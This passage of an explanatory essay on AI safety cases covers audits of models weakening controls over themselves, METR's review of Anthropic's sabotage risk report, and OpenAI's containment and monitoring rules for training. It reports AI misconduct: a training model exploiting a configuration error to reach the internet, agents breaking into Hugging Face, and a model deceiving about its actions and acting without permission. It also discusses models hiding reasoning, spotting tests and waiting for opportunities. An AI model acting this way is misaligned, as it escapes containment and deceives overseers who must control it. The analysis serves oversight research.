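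The Beam developers say the audits measure how often a model takes an opportunity to weaken a control over itself. The audits don't show that the model could defeat real controls or would try to in deployment. To do so, it would also need the ability, a real opportunity, and a tendency that persists when the situation doesn't look artificial. A high score is therefore not proof of danger. A model might also behave well only when it suspects a test, so a low score doesn't prove safety.

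### METR's review of Anthropic's report

The same uncertainty appears in the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic considers eight ways the model's autonomous actions could contribute to a later catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or corrupting the training data of future models. Anthropic also makes four general claims, which METR rated separately.

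| Anthropic's claim | Rigor of the analysis | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. | Sufficient | Agree |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. | Sufficient | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. | Significant issues | Uncertain |
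| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards. | Significant issues | Agree |

The second claim gives little assurance without the third, which concerns the detection rate. METR expects that models can recognize some of the artificial scenarios, and it wanted a deeper analysis of how this affects their behavior. It also knew of low-severity misaligned behavior that the assessment had missed. These misses are direct evidence that the detection rate is below 100%, though they don't show how often the assessment would miss more severe behavior.

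METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". Because METR was uncertain about the third claim, much of the support for this conclusion has to come from other evidence. Anthropic partly relied on the new model's similarity to Claude Opus 4.5, but METR thought the changes in scale and training might be too large for this similarity to be strongly reassuring. The main evidence for limits on the model's autonomous abilities was a small survey of Anthropic employees, which METR didn't trust to catch worrying new abilities.

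METR also says that it would be less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence against frequent or obvious failures, but much weaker evidence against a model that waits for a better opportunity, since such a model would also cause no incidents at first. It is also unavailable for decisions made before release.

METR had far more access than the DeepMind reviewers. Anthropic gave it an unredacted report and a draft of an internal critique, and answered more than two dozen questions. Some answers resolved or weakened METR's objections, while others revealed problems. For example, Anthropic disclosed that a test of the model's ability to complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological flaws, and that the true score was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly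 more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Both adjustments are correct, because an error in one experiment is also process evidence about the rest.

The public report doesn't contain everything that Anthropic told METR, so other readers can't fully repeat the assessment. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February and March versions and explained the differences. In May, METR (2026) published two more reviews, these of Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI systems automating research and development. Access can't fully explain why the DeepMind reviewers and METR reached different verdicts. METR judged a risk estimate and counted safeguards and deployment experience in its favor, while the DeepMind reviewers judged whether one argument could support a high-stakes decision.

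### What OpenAI asks for before training continues

A safety case usually supports the release or use of a finished system. OpenAI has begun to apply the idea to training, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. This makes sense because a model under development can already act through the tools its developers give it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful actions. OpenAI said it first wanted to validate its safeguards in smaller runs and gather more evidence of alignment.

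On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for such training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts, which can be read as sub-claims:

- **Alignment.** The training doesn't reward misbehavior. Developers should clean the training data, penalize models that exploit flaws in a task, and track how often models recognize that they are being tested, with thresholds that block further progress.
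- **Containment.** The model can't reach systems outside its training environment. Developers should keep testing the barriers, and store records of the model's actions in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** People will learn of harmful actions in time. A live system should catch most of them, alert somebody on duty and pause the run.

The guidelines are recommendations, and OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". It doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

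OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) extends the approach to the three stages of research, use by employees, and release to customers. A model must pass a safety review before it advances to the next stage. During research, when the model's alignment is least certain, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring. As the model gains access to more systems, the safety argument depends more on alignment. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

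These protections can fail for the same reason, as the detector's camera and radar could. A model that recognizes tests and leaves its intentions out of its written reasoning could weaken both the evidence for its alignment and the monitoring.

Some of OpenAI's claims about monitoring are specific enough to test. In August, the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't dismiss a serious alert within another 30. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the November post, a new control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of the command. Together, these figures suggest a delay of about an hour between a concern surfacing and the model stopping. They don't limit how long a concern takes to surface, which is the difficult part, as it was in Barrett and colleagues'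 cyber-misuse case.

Containment has failed once since the July attack. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, until engineers had changed the system. In Assurance 2.0 terms, this was a sustained defeater, meaning a doubt about the containment claim that was found to be valid. A written assurance case is useful only if a sustained defeater stops work until the system is changed.

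OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and more willing to continue a task without asking permission. The decision shows that the company's tests can detect some kinds of misalignment and that a bad result can stop a release, but not how well the tests detect misalignment in a model that is trying to pass them. Mowshowitz was unsure that OpenAI's approach to training would be enough, but thought that fully implementing it would be far better than current practice.

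### What outsiders can check

OpenAI makes the decisions at each stage internally. The November post says that a safety advisory group may review them and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Readers can check whether the argument is coherent and whether the company later reports incidents that contradict it, but not whether anyone cleaned the training data, how often the monitors miss something, or what evidence a reviewer saw before approving the next stage.

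*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a remedy in which outside evaluators work within a developer. They could search the records of training runs for worrying behavior, test the final model, and continue to observe it in use. Testing the final model typically requires only the ability to send it queries, so embedding matters most during training and while the model is in use.

Training records may be the most valuable process evidence. Scheming-related behavior can increase during training and then disappear from view if the model stops writing out its reasoning or learns to phrase it innocently. An evaluator who sees only the finished model would find nothing, but one who had followed the training run would know that the behavior had once been visible and would give the clean final test less weight.

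Embedded evaluators would depend on the developer for access and might become reluctant to risk losing it. They would also need an agreed standard for judging what they find, which the White House accord doesn't provide. Even so, independent evaluators with access to training records could answer questions that outsiders can't settle, however carefully they read.

The same lack of access affects a company that builds a product on someone else's model. A car maker can ask the detector's supplier for a component safety case and use it in the case for the car. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues say that customers of frontier developers would benefit from something similar, which the developers don't currently make available (*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, 2026).

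### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

People used to learn a lot about a system by writing a good safety case for it, but that may be becoming less true. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that developers are under increasing time pressure and that AI tools can generate coherent documents without anyone understanding them. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon.

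*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) presents a more serious version of this worry. Some developers hope to have AI agents do alignment research and build the safety cases for successor models. The paper argues that this could produce catastrophically misleading safety cases and lead researchers to trust a badly misaligned model, even if no agent was attempting sabotage. A reviewer therefore can't dismiss the danger just by showing that the agents were honest.

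The August 2026 proposal by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues would make the decision-maker's understanding something to assess. That person should understand the decision, how people have framed it, the safety argument, and the system in its surroundings. A document called an Understanding Basis explains why the available understanding is good enough. It covers whether the argument is coherent, supported by facts and consistent with outside knowledge, and whether its simplifications are close enough to the truth.

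On that basis, the decision-maker then makes a personal claim, "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D". To support it, she has to show that she can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise each of the four things. She also records what she doesn't understand and whether it matters. For the pedestrian detector, an examiner might ask an executive to predict what would happen to the top-level claim if the suspected leak of images turned out to be real, which someone who had read only the summary would probably struggle to do.

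The team tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They found they could apply it to both, and doing so led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. They also devised tests for decision-makers, but nobody has taken them yet, so it is unknown whether the tests would distinguish an executive who understands a model from one who has rehearsed the answers.

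A good score also wouldn't remove a conflict of interest, because an executive can fully understand a risk and still accept it to meet a launch date. The proposal would make it harder for the person signing to claim they didn't know about the risks. For example, the Nimrod wing commander would have had to read the open hazards if he had needed to explain them before signing.
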